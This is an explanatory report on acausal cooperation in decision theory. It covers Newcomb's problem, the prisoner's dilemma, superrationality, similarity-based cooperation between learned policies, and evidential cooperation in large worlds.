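# Acausal cooperation in decision theory: simulating a particular agent or reasoning about many similar ones

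## The prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about them

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents whose choices do not cause or influence one another. The agents cannot exchange messages or punish each other afterwards, and they may never learn what the other did, so they cannot rely on the contracts, reputation and repeated dealings that explain most ordinary cooperation. Some decision theorists hold that a self-interested agent can still have a reason to help, because one agent's choice can depend on another's without being caused by it. Others think this argument mistakes evidence of a good outcome for a way to bring it about. The dispute grew out of two puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

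### The standard game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences that gave it its name. Two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. This report uses the version with the following payoffs throughout and calls it "the standard game". The row player's payoff is listed first.

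| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers stand for everything a player cares about, so they already include any goodwill towards the other player. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 3 and cooperating brings 2. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so decision theorists say it *dominates* cooperating. The other player can reason the same way, but if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. Players who expect to meet again may cooperate for fear of losing future cooperation, but the standard game has a single round.

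The dominance argument treats the other player's choice as fixed but unknown, and ignores any evidence that a player's own choice might give about it. If the two players think alike, that evidence may be strong, because a player who decides to cooperate has reason to expect that the other has done the same. The theories below disagree about whether players should consider this evidence when choosing.

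### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem produces the same conflict with only one player. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor studied the player and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

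| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) states conditions that usual descriptions of Newcomb's problem leave implicit. The player has ample time to think after the predictor has closed the boxes, plays only once, cares only about the money and knows how reliable the predictor is. The player also has no private knowledge, such as having a headache or having hated a course in decision theory, that would make the predictor more or less reliable in this case. Neal writes that the argument has gone on for fifty-seven years without a consensus. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

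**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacy with auspiciousness, and says that a good decision aims at the good itself and not at signs of it. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 formulation, the agent lists the ways in which the things it cares about might depend causally on its act, and weights each by its probability, without conditioning on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already full or empty. If the probability that it is full is p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both, whatever the value of p. The same reasoning leads to defection in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

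**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. One event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will too, although the first toss doesn't affect the second. Likewise, taking only the opaque box is evidence that it is full. With a 99% predictor, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, given that one takes only the opaque box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, given that one takes both. Evidential decision theorists therefore take one box. According to Lewis in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, they see the situation as a choice between a million and a thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction between CDT and EDT in 1978.

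**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed it, compare the player and the predictor's model of the player to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one calculator show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can infer what the other shows for the same sum, and nobody imagines the answer changing on only one of them. Likewise, a player following FDT treats their own choice and that of a competent predictor's model as changing together, and so takes one box. EDT gives the same answer here, but the theories disagree about the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the simplest version of EDT, one should refrain, because smoking would be evidence of having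 the lesion. (On some refined versions, one should smoke, but also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.) A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, and the correlation is to that extent merely statistical. Its proposers acknowledge a difficulty with FDT, which is that the agent must reason about what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and there is no satisfactory general account of how to do that.

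**Updatelessness** means following the policy that looked best before certain information arrived. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the player to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. A player who sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and both CDT and EDT recommend doing so. An updateless player instead follows the policy that looked best before seeing the boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of leaving the thousand is worth about $990,000 and a policy of taking it about $11,000, so the updateless player leaves it, as does a follower of FDT.

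Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, extended the idea to a case in which a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. The coin comes up tails, and Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 less half of $100, which is $4,950. After tails, paying simply loses $100, but an updateless agent still pays. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gave the first general procedure of this kind. When Dai's algorithm receives an input, it keeps considering the possible worlds that the input rules out. It looks for every place where its own program, or a logically equivalent one, runs on that input, and picks the output with the best expected results over all the worlds its preferences cover.

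### Lewis's argument that the puzzles are one

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles differ only in inessential details. He first retold the prisoner's dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. If he leaves it, he gets nothing for doing so, but his partner receives $1,000,000. If both leave their boxes, each gets $1,000,000. If both take them, each gets $1,000. If only one takes his box, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each prisoner's payoffs rank in the same order as in the standard game.

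Each prisoner can take a thousand or leave it. He also gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand, and nothing he does now affects whether that happens. Newcomb's problem is the same, except that the million depends on a prediction that the player will leave his thousand. Lewis removed this difference by taking away the inessential parts of the prediction.

The prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come before the player's choice. Placing it in the past guarantees that the player cannot affect it, but a simultaneous or later process would do as well if the player had no influence on it. Nobody needs to make a prediction at all, so long as the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* warrant one. The obvious way to do this is to build a replica of the player, put it in a replica of his predicament and see what it does. For Lewis, the replica could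 be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be a poor likeness, since the theories conflict even when the process does little better than chance. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, namely the fellow prisoner. Each prisoner thus plays the predictor's part for the other, which makes a prisoner's dilemma "two Newcomb Problems side by side".

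Lewis's argument implies that someone who takes one box because one-boxers tend to get the million has the same reason to cooperate with a like-minded partner. Anyone who rejects that reason in one puzzle should reject it in the other. The argument doesn't show that anyone should cooperate, and Lewis himself would take both boxes and defect, however alike the prisoners were and however sure they were of deciding alike.

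José Luis Bermúdez objects that a player in a true prisoner's dilemma has, by definition, no knowledge of what the other will choose, whereas Newcomb's player knows that choice and prediction are correlated. Neal replies that this is a quarrel over terminology. That seems right, because two people who believe they think alike can face these payoffs and have to choose, whatever the situation is called.

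### How strong the dependence must be

For an evidential reasoner in the standard game, everything turns on two conditional probabilities. Cooperating brings 2 if the other cooperates and 0 otherwise. Defecting brings 3 if the other cooperates and 1 otherwise, which is a certain 1 plus a further 2 if the other cooperates. Seen from one player's side, then:

- value of cooperating = 2·P(they cooperate | I cooperate)
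- value of defecting = 1 + 2·P(they cooperate | I defect)

Call the difference between the two probabilities the *dependence*, or d:

d = P(they cooperate | I cooperate) − P(they cooperate | I defect)

Subtracting the second value from the first gives 2d − 1, so cooperating is better when d > 1/2. A causal decision theorist defects whatever the value of d, because they use the same unconditional probability for both options, which always makes defection better by 1. A follower of FDT counts a dependence only if it comes from the agent's own decision procedure being run or represented elsewhere.

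Much of the literature states the condition in terms of the probability that the two players choose the same act. Suppose this probability is m whichever act one chooses. The other player then cooperates with probability m if one cooperates and 1 − m if one defects. The dependence d is the difference between these, 2m − 1, so it exceeds 1/2 exactly when m exceeds 3/4.

When the chance of a match differs between the two acts, the 75% threshold applies to their average, as in Lewis's version. He let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and showed that the theories conflict when average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 with his dollar amounts. In the standard game, defecting always gains 1 and the other's cooperation is always worth 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.75. Average reliability equals (1 + d)/2, so Lewis's condition is equivalent to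 d > r.

Defecting can be worth more even when a cooperator is almost sure of a match, because d also depends on how often the partner cooperates when one defects. If a partner cooperates 95% of the time when one cooperates and 60% of the time when one defects, d is only 0.35. Cooperating is then worth 1.9 and defecting 2.2. Such a partner is cooperative in most cases anyway, and only a modest part of that cooperation is correlated with one's own.

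### Two ways the dependence could arise

In moving from Newcomb's predictor to a fellow prisoner, Lewis passes over the fact that the predictor examines a particular player and the prisoner examines nobody. Neal, whose prisoners are two embezzlers named Alice and Sue, points out that if Sue is a passable simulation of Alice, she is just as good a simulation of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type. This difference separates the two proposed reasons for acausal cooperation, one based on simulating a particular agent and the other on reasoning about many similar ones.

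On the *simulation route*, each agent predicts what a particular other agent will do, whether by running it, proving facts about it or some other method, and makes its own help depend on the result. A one-sided version occurs whenever someone trusts a stranger after judging their character. Derek Parfit introduced a case in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The later payment cannot cause the earlier lift, yet travellers who would pay tend to get one and the rest tend not to. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that CDT and EDT both advise against paying once the traveller is safely in the city, so a traveller who foresees following that advice cannot honestly promise to pay. A traveller who follows FDT would pay on arrival, and so can promise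 honestly and get the lift.

On the *statistical route*, an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence about the choices of many similar agents, none of whom it models individually. For example, if a supporter of a proposal in a large referendum regards herself as typical of its supporters, her decision to vote is evidence that many of them will vote too. Under EDT, this can give her a reason to vote even if she is purely selfish and her own vote almost certainly won't decide the result. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has treated voting as a many-player prisoner's dilemma in this way. Neal accepts that EDT implies she should vote, but thinks EDT is wrong.

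Both routes need a large d, but it has a different source in each. On the simulation route, the other agent's act follows from a model of this agent, and d grows with the model's accuracy. On the statistical route, d depends on the agent's ignorance of how common cooperation is. Neal supposes that an unknown fraction of the population cooperates, so a member who finds herself cooperating raises her estimates of that fraction and of the chance that the next member will cooperate. If she already knew the fraction and knew that members chose independently, she would learn nothing from her own choice and d would be zero. With Lewis's payoffs, a little ignorance is enough. Neal calculates that EDT favours cooperating until she knows as much as she would from watching about 1,000 earlier cases, evenly split between cooperation and defection. The standard game requires a much larger d. A player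 who starts out thinking every fraction equally likely will put the chance that the other cooperates at 2/3 after cooperating herself and at 1/3 after defecting, so d is 1/3, which is not enough.

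## Cooperating with one agent who decides as you do

Suppose a player in the standard game faces an exact copy of herself. Both are deterministic and in exactly the same situation. Whatever she does, her copy does too, so the two outcomes in which only one of them defects can't occur. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. According to the *twin argument*, she should therefore cooperate, and she should do the same with anyone who decides much as she does.

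The copy is certain to cooperate if she cooperates and to defect if she defects, so the dependence d is 1, the largest value it can take. The dominance argument depends on the payoffs of 3 and 0, which belong to outcomes she knows won't happen. A causal decision theorist still defects, as with any other partner.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) traces the argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966 without pressing it and later supported a different solution. In this early version, each player knows that the other, though not a copy, is completely rational and in the same position. Whatever one finally decides, the other must therefore decide too, just as two good students who work the same sum must get the same answer. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took the idea further in 1977 and again in 1985, defending what *Common Knowledge and Davis's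 Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Reiner 1995) calls the argument from symmetry, which makes cooperation the rational act in a single round under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Davis as a sympathetic source and the game theorist Ken Binmore for an extended rebuttal.

### From exact copies to rational strangers

Two players can decide alike in the prisoner's dilemma and still be separate individuals. Howard imagines two computer programs that use the same subroutine for this game but differ in everything else. He uses this example to answer the objection that a player and her copy are really one individual, so there is no game for them to play. The two programs don't share an interest either. If each cared about the pair's total, each would value mutual cooperation at 4, a lone defection by either at 3 and mutual defection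 at 2, and the dilemma would disappear.

People could be near copies in the same limited way. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines near copies of a person, one of whom has forgotten a childhood memory while another is better at basketball. One may read the rules of the game in Times New Roman and another in Arial. These differences don't affect how they reason about the game, so d stays close to 1. It falls when the differences do affect their reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that two near copies reach the same verdict, which is equally likely to favor either act, but each has an independent 10% chance of departing from it. Their acts then match 82% of the time and d is 0.64, which is enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate in the standard game. If the chance of departing is 15%, their acts match 74.5% of the time and d is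 0.49, which is just too low.

Oesterheld weakens the likeness further in a *donation game* with twenty players. A player who cooperates gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a player who defects gives herself $5. The players can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money. Each gets $38 (19 × $2) if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting.

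Cooperating costs an evidential reasoner $5, and each additional cooperator among the others is worth $2 to her. She should therefore cooperate if doing so raises the number of other cooperators she expects by more than 2.5. If the dependence between her choice and each of the other nineteen players' choices is d, that number rises by 19d, so d has to exceed only about 0.13. This threshold is low because there are so many other players. It corresponds to a 57% chance that any given player chooses as she does, compared with 75% in the standard game.

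In one version of the donation game, the organiser writes to the players that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. Here d is based on the organiser's testimony, so the players have to trust him, and he has to have identified the kind of similarity that affects this decision. Oesterheld writes that even after receiving such a letter, he wouldn't regard his own decision as determining the others' with near certainty, although he would cooperate in some circumstances.

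In another version, the organiser says only that all the players are rational. They may have nothing else in common, so d now depends on the assumption that rationality permits only one answer. A player who hasn't yet worked out the answer can know that if she decides by reasoning, she and everyone else will do the rational thing. That would make d as high as it is for exact copies, but only while she regards the question as open. If she were already convinced that defecting is rational, cooperating would be evidence that she had made a mistake, and would tell her almost nothing about the others. Oesterheld prefers arguments from similarity, which he considers more rigorous and more widely applicable, since there is usually no authority to vouch for everyone's rationality.

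### Hofstadter's argument

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter based his argument for cooperation on the players' shared rationality. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each friend was to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would apply in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would receive $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. With eleven cooperators and nine defectors, the cooperators would get $30 each and the defectors $63 each.

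Hofstadter reasons that if reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone who relies on reasoning alone must arrive at it. Either all the rational players cooperate or all of them defect. Each has only to ask which she would prefer, and $57 is more than $19. He calls this *superrationality*. Superrational players are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on without end. (Fourteen of his friends defected.)

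He knew that this could sound like a belief in magic, so he answered with an example from arithmetic. A schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different counties both divide 507 by 13. She first gets 49, then checks her work and corrects it to 39. She now expects that he wrote 39 too, but she doesn't think her correction changed his answer. Likewise, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise her beliefs about what the others have written, even if their sealed replies are already on the table in front of her.

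The comparison explains how the players could reach the same answer without influencing each other, but not which answer they will reach. Preferring 49 can't make it the right answer to the division, whereas Hofstadter's argument that cooperating is right relies on the players preferring $57 to $19. A causal decision theorist can accept that all rational players will do the same thing and still hold that they will all defect.

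Hofstadter has a better reply to anyone who defects hoping to be the only one. He imagines a music lover who plans to attend one of two simultaneous concerts and wishes her friend Jane would attend the other and report on it. Jane's report would be valuable because the two friends have nearly identical taste, but that also means Jane will choose the same concert. Similarly, a player who relies on the others to be as clever as she is can't expect them to miss the argument that persuaded her to defect.

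In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher applied similar reasoning to ethics. On his view, an act can be a means to an outcome it doesn't cause, as long as the outcome would occur if one acted that way. Someone who makes a sacrifice to help a stranger can then reason that people who think as she does would help her if their positions were reversed. Drescher calls this relation *subjunctive reciprocity*, after the grammatical mood of "would", and grounds altruism in it. Unlike ordinary reciprocity, it doesn't depend on the recipient later returning the help, so it can give a reason to help people who will never be able to do so. It also requires a broader similarity between agents than cooperation between two prisoners who face the same choice. A helper and a person in need are in different positions, so the helper has to assume that a shared way of thinking would carry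 over from one position to the other.

### The best outcome in which all act alike

Hofstadter's rule can be stated exactly for *symmetric* games, in which all players have the same options and swapping two players only swaps their payoffs. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, defines a *Hofstadter equilibrium* as an outcome in which all players choose the same option and get at least as much as they would from any other shared choice. In a payoff table, this is the best entry on the diagonal. A *Nash equilibrium*, the usual solution in game theory, is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. Fourny compares the two in three games, leaving randomised choices aside.

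| Game | Payoffs if both choose alike | Payoffs if they differ | Nash equilibria | Hofstadter equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate: 2 each; defect: 1 each | Defector 3, cooperator 0 | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Chicken | Swerve: 2 each; go straight: 0 each | Straight 3, swerver 1 | One swerves, one goes straight | Both swerve |
| Choosing a meal | Pizza: 2 each; sushi: 1 each | 0 each | Both pizza, or both sushi | Both pizza |

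Superrational players never do worse than the amount they could guarantee themselves. If everyone chose the option with the highest worst-case payoff, each player would get at least that payoff. The Hofstadter equilibrium is by definition at least as good as any outcome in which all players choose alike, so it gives each player at least that much too.

Players can also share a policy of choosing at random, but this gains them nothing in the standard game. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects a payoff of 1 + p, which is highest when p is 1. Randomising does help in a game that Hofstadter calls the *Platonia dilemma*. A wealthy eccentric offers a billion dollars to any of twenty people who asks for it, but pays only if exactly one of them asks. Nobody wins if they all ask or if none of them does.

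If each player instead sends a telegram with probability p, a given player wins when she sends one and the other nineteen don't, which has probability p(1 − p)^19. This is highest when p is 1/20, so each player can roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. Her chance of winning is then about 1.9%, worth about $19 million on average, and the chance that somebody wins is about 38%.

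A player who loses her roll may think she has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that anyone who would do this never decided to abide by the die. The players' rolls are independent, but the players think alike and so follow the same policy. If she would ignore a bad roll, so would the others, and then twenty telegrams would arrive and nobody would win.

### Submitting a policy that responds to likeness

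Hofstadter and Drescher discussed only informally agents who are similar but not exact copies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal model in which two people, the *principals*, each submit a policy to play the game for them. Before acting, the only information each policy has about the other is a single number, usually with some random noise, that indicates how much the two policies differ. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might see that they came from the same code base.

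The simplest policies cooperate if the number is no higher than a threshold and defect otherwise. In one example, the number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently for each policy. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half of the time. If both principals submit a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate.

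Suppose one principal tries to exploit this by lowering her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her policy cooperates only when its noise is at most 0.8, and the other policy only when its noise is at most 0.9. In the standard game, she gains 1 whenever her policy defects, which it does 20% of the time, and loses 2 whenever the other policy defects, which it does 10% of the time, so she breaks even. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the standard game is a borderline case. If the other's cooperation benefited her any more, she would lose by deviating. The other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as her own, and an evidential reasoner in the standard game is also indifferent when d is one half.

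Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with this evenly distributed noise, the game between threshold policies has two kinds of equilibrium: either both policies always defect, or both principals submit the same threshold, which can be anywhere above zero up to the largest possible noise. The amount of noise doesn't matter by itself, because the principals can scale their thresholds to match it, but the shape of its distribution does. If the noise follows a bell curve, no equilibrium threshold in the standard game lies above the peak, so the policies cooperate at most half the time.

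A contrived measure of difference can also support unequal equilibria, such as one in which one policy always cooperates and the other does so only two-thirds of the time. Such a measure may count a policy as different from its own copy, which conflicts with the ordinary idea of similarity. The researchers rule out unequal results at the best equilibrium by requiring, among other conditions, that a policy never seem more similar to a different policy than to its own copy. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, a principal who was getting less than the other could then do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

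The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a harder prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means reproducing one complicated mathematical function and defecting means reproducing another. Mutual cooperation scored −1 for each player and mutual defection −5. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. A policy of cooperating only with similar policies improves a network's score when the other network already has such a policy, and neither network was likely to find one by chance.

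In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. All of these networks learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. After the networks had trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still partly cooperated, and the average score over all the runs was about −2.77. This is good evidence that learning can sustain such cooperation once it is established, and weaker evidence that it would arise unaided. Even with the preparation, the networks cooperated almost completely only at the start and quickly became less cooperative. The researchers add that practice against random opponents may not prepare a network for a trained opponent that tries to exploit it.

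A principal can accept all of this without accepting EDT. Lowering her threshold changes the number that the other policy receives and so causes it to cooperate less, and CDT takes such effects into account. Oesterheld's 2017 paper has a case that depends on the same point. An infallible being announces that it will copy someone overnight and make her play the donation game against the copies the next day, for a thousand times the usual stakes. A causal decision theorist who doesn't care about her copies would still do well to spend the evening hypnotising herself into cooperating, because whatever she does to herself before the copying affects all of them. Once the copies exist, she can no longer affect them this way. The results on policies therefore give her no reason to cooperate with an existing twin, unless she committed herself in time.

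### What the argument takes for granted

The twin argument requires players to be alike and to recognise that they are. Senci (2021) says the arguments from symmetry rest on the players' alleged ability to see that they face the same situation and that their strategies are the same. A player who is unsure whether the other has noticed the symmetry should expect a lower d, even if the two would reason identically once both had noticed it.

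Similarity between agents can also increase their doubt about whether the others will cooperate. Hofstadter describes a game invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. The Hofstadter equilibrium is for everyone to refrain. Unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, refraining is also the best reply when everyone else refrains, so even a causal decision theorist would refrain if she trusted the others to do so.

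But refraining has an expected value above $100 only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they act independently, each must have less than about an 11% chance of pressing. A player who notices herself wavering has reason to think that the others are wavering too, which makes pressing more attractive to her, and the same reasoning applies to them. Hofstadter calls this *reverberant doubt* and suggests that brilliant logicians might fall into it sooner than amiable slow thinkers.

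Superrationality does not always single out one choice. If pizza and sushi had equal payoffs, both would be Hofstadter equilibria, and two strangers who knew only that they were both rational could not settle on one. LessWrong's entry on superrationality notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory and relied on particular examples. Those examples are symmetric, and "the same choice" no longer has a clear meaning when players have different options or stakes. However, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) proposes an equilibrium for some asymmetric games. It assumes that each player's prediction of the other would change if the other acted differently.

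## Cooperating with many similar agents in a very large universe

The twin argument applies only between agents who make decisions in much the same way, and such agents are rare. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality are usually not met on Earth, because people already know a good deal about how others behave and so learn little about them from their own choices. His 2017 paper applies the idea to a universe so large that most of its inhabitants can never exchange a signal. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, using "multiverse" for any universe, or collection of universes, that holds enough agents. It is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, hosts the paper and some of the later work, but CLR's *Overview* says that ECL is not a current research priority.

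The argument has four premises:

1. The universe probably contains very many agents whom nobody on Earth can affect.
2. Some of them make decisions much as a given person on Earth does, but value different things.
3. Each can sometimes promote the others' values at little cost to its own.
4. When one of these agents chooses to help, its choice is evidence that the others help too.

If all four hold, an agent that cares about what happens far away should expect its values to be better satisfied across the universe as a whole if it helps than if it doesn't.

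Each agent helps the others by bringing about, in its own region, something that agents elsewhere want to exist, without the agents sending each other anything. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to her, or she can help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, an art lover lives in a world that already holds most of what could interest her, but also a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps, and each stands to gain far more than she gives up.

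### Why there may be very many agents

In *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil give three physical grounds for the first premise, and only one of them needs to be true. Space may be infinite, and Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that this was the simplest and most popular model. According to eternal inflation, a widely held account of the early universe, the universe we observe is one bubble among many. According to the Everett or many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, many of which contain agents.

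Not all versions of a very large universe support the argument equally well. Nearby Everett branches contain near copies of people on Earth. Their choices should closely match ours, but they mostly share our values already, so we have less to gain from cooperating with them. If there is only a single finite universe, it is still many times larger than the part we can observe, but estimates of how often intelligent life arises vary so widely that even that universe might hold too few agents.

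Someone who is unsure about the physics may still have reason to act as if the universe is large. Oesterheld points out that even if there is only a 50% chance that other civilisations exist, one's decisions matter much more if they do, because many other agents then decide the same way. This reasoning depends on one's values. A person who wants to raise average welfare has more influence over the average in a small universe, and so might act as if the universe is small.

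### Similar decisions and different values

If every agent who reasoned well arrived at the same values, ECL would have almost no point, since each would promote those values anyway. Oesterheld argues that this is unlikely, because a decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue its goals, but not what those goals are. He imagines a donation game among twenty sadists who receive, instead of dollars, hours in which to torture someone. The argument for cooperating applies equally to them and to players who want money, although it would be morally better if the sadists all defected.

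CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* makes the same point with one agent who wants apples and another who wants money. If each can press a button for a reward and cares equally about getting it, they face the same decision. Both works also note from experience that people who share an outlook on decision theory often disagree about values, and vice versa.

These observations show that agents can reason similarly while having different values. They leave open how much one can infer from one's own choice about an agent whose values differ, and the case for ECL depends heavily on that.

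### How numbers can make up for weak dependence

The threshold for d is 1/2 in the standard game but only about 0.13 in the donation game with twenty players. Oesterheld considers far more agents. He supposes that 99.99% of them don't correlate with us at all on whether to cooperate superrationally, many because they have never heard of the idea. If a billion others remain, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if we cooperate than if we defect.

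Oesterheld argues that ECL usually has a different structure from *Pascal's mugging*, although both can involve multiplying a tiny number by an enormous one. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises a reward so large that paying has the higher expected value, however improbable the promise is. Anyone who pays almost certainly gets nothing. Oesterheld illustrates the usual structure of ECL with a box of a million balls, each of which has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue ones. Similarly, if one's choice had an independent 1% chance of tipping each of a billion agents towards cooperation, the number tipped would almost certainly be within 20,000 of 10 million.

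The reply depends on the chances being largely independent. If there were instead a 1% chance of tipping all billion agents and a 99% chance of tipping none, the expected number tipped would still be 10 million, but cooperating would most likely achieve nothing.

The statistical route can't provide complete independence, because on Neal's account one's choice is evidence about all the others at once, through the unknown fraction who cooperate. Suppose someone knows about as much as she would from watching a hundred earlier cases, evenly split between cooperation and defection. Then d is about 0.01, so among a billion agents she expects about 10 million more cooperators if she cooperates than if she defects. Her estimate of the total is uncertain by about 50 million in either direction. She can't be confident that any particular 10 million people will cooperate because of what her choice indicates,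 but she isn't relying on a remote possibility either, since the whole range of likely numbers is higher if she cooperates.

Some doubts apply to all the agents at once. If the universe is small or EDT is wrong, supposing that there are many agents does not spread the risk. Someone who gave one chance in a trillion to the premises that the universe is very large and that EDT is right, and cooperated anyway because the stakes were so high, would be in much the same position as someone who pays the mugger. Supporters of ECL answer that neither premise is anywhere near that improbable.

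### How much help is worth giving

Having many more cooperators benefits an agent only if enough of their help goes to its own values. Oesterheld calculates when this happens for n agents whose choices match perfectly. Each agent can produce either a gain of u for its own values or a gain of b for the values of each of k agents picked at random from the n. No agent's values overlap or conflict with another's.

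If one agent keeps to its own values, they all do, and it gets u. If it helps, all n agents help, and each of them has a k/n chance of picking it. The gain it can expect is therefore

n × (k/n) × b = kb

and helping is better when kb > u. When k is 1, an agent should help someone else's values whenever it can do more for them than for its own. Its own values get no priority in its own region, even though it adopted the rule only to promote them.

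Perfect matches will be rare, so let d be the dependence between each pair of agents. An agent that helps can then expect dkb more help from the others, so it should help when dkb > u. With a single beneficiary, this agrees with Oesterheld's two-player formula, b > u/d. For example, if each player is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, d is 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of what the player gives up by helping.

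The population size, n, doesn't appear in this condition because a larger population has more helpers, but they divide their help among more agents. If d is 0.01 and each act helps one agent, the benefit to that agent has to be more than a hundred times the helper's loss, whether there are a thousand agents or a billion.

When d is small, cooperation requires a large k, the number of agents who benefit from each act. In the twenty-player donation game, k is 19. In a large universe it could be enormous, since an act that promotes a value benefits every agent who holds that value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* relies on this. When an agent moves $1 from something that only it values to something that all the correlated agents value, the others do the same, so each gives up a little of what only it values and gets much more of what they all value.

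### Helping agents who cannot return the help

In Oesterheld's calculation, an agent doesn't need to help the same agents who help it. He illustrates this with the *donation circle*, in which each of six players can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. In a circle of three, Alice can give to Bella, Bella to Clara, and Clara to Alice. Bella can't repay Alice, but if Alice and Clara think alike, Alice's decision to give is evidence that Clara gives too. If that evidence raises Alice's probability that Clara gives by d, Alice expects $5 × d more from Clara. Giving costs her $2, so she should give if d is above 0.4. If all three give, each receives $5, compared with $2 if all three keep their money.

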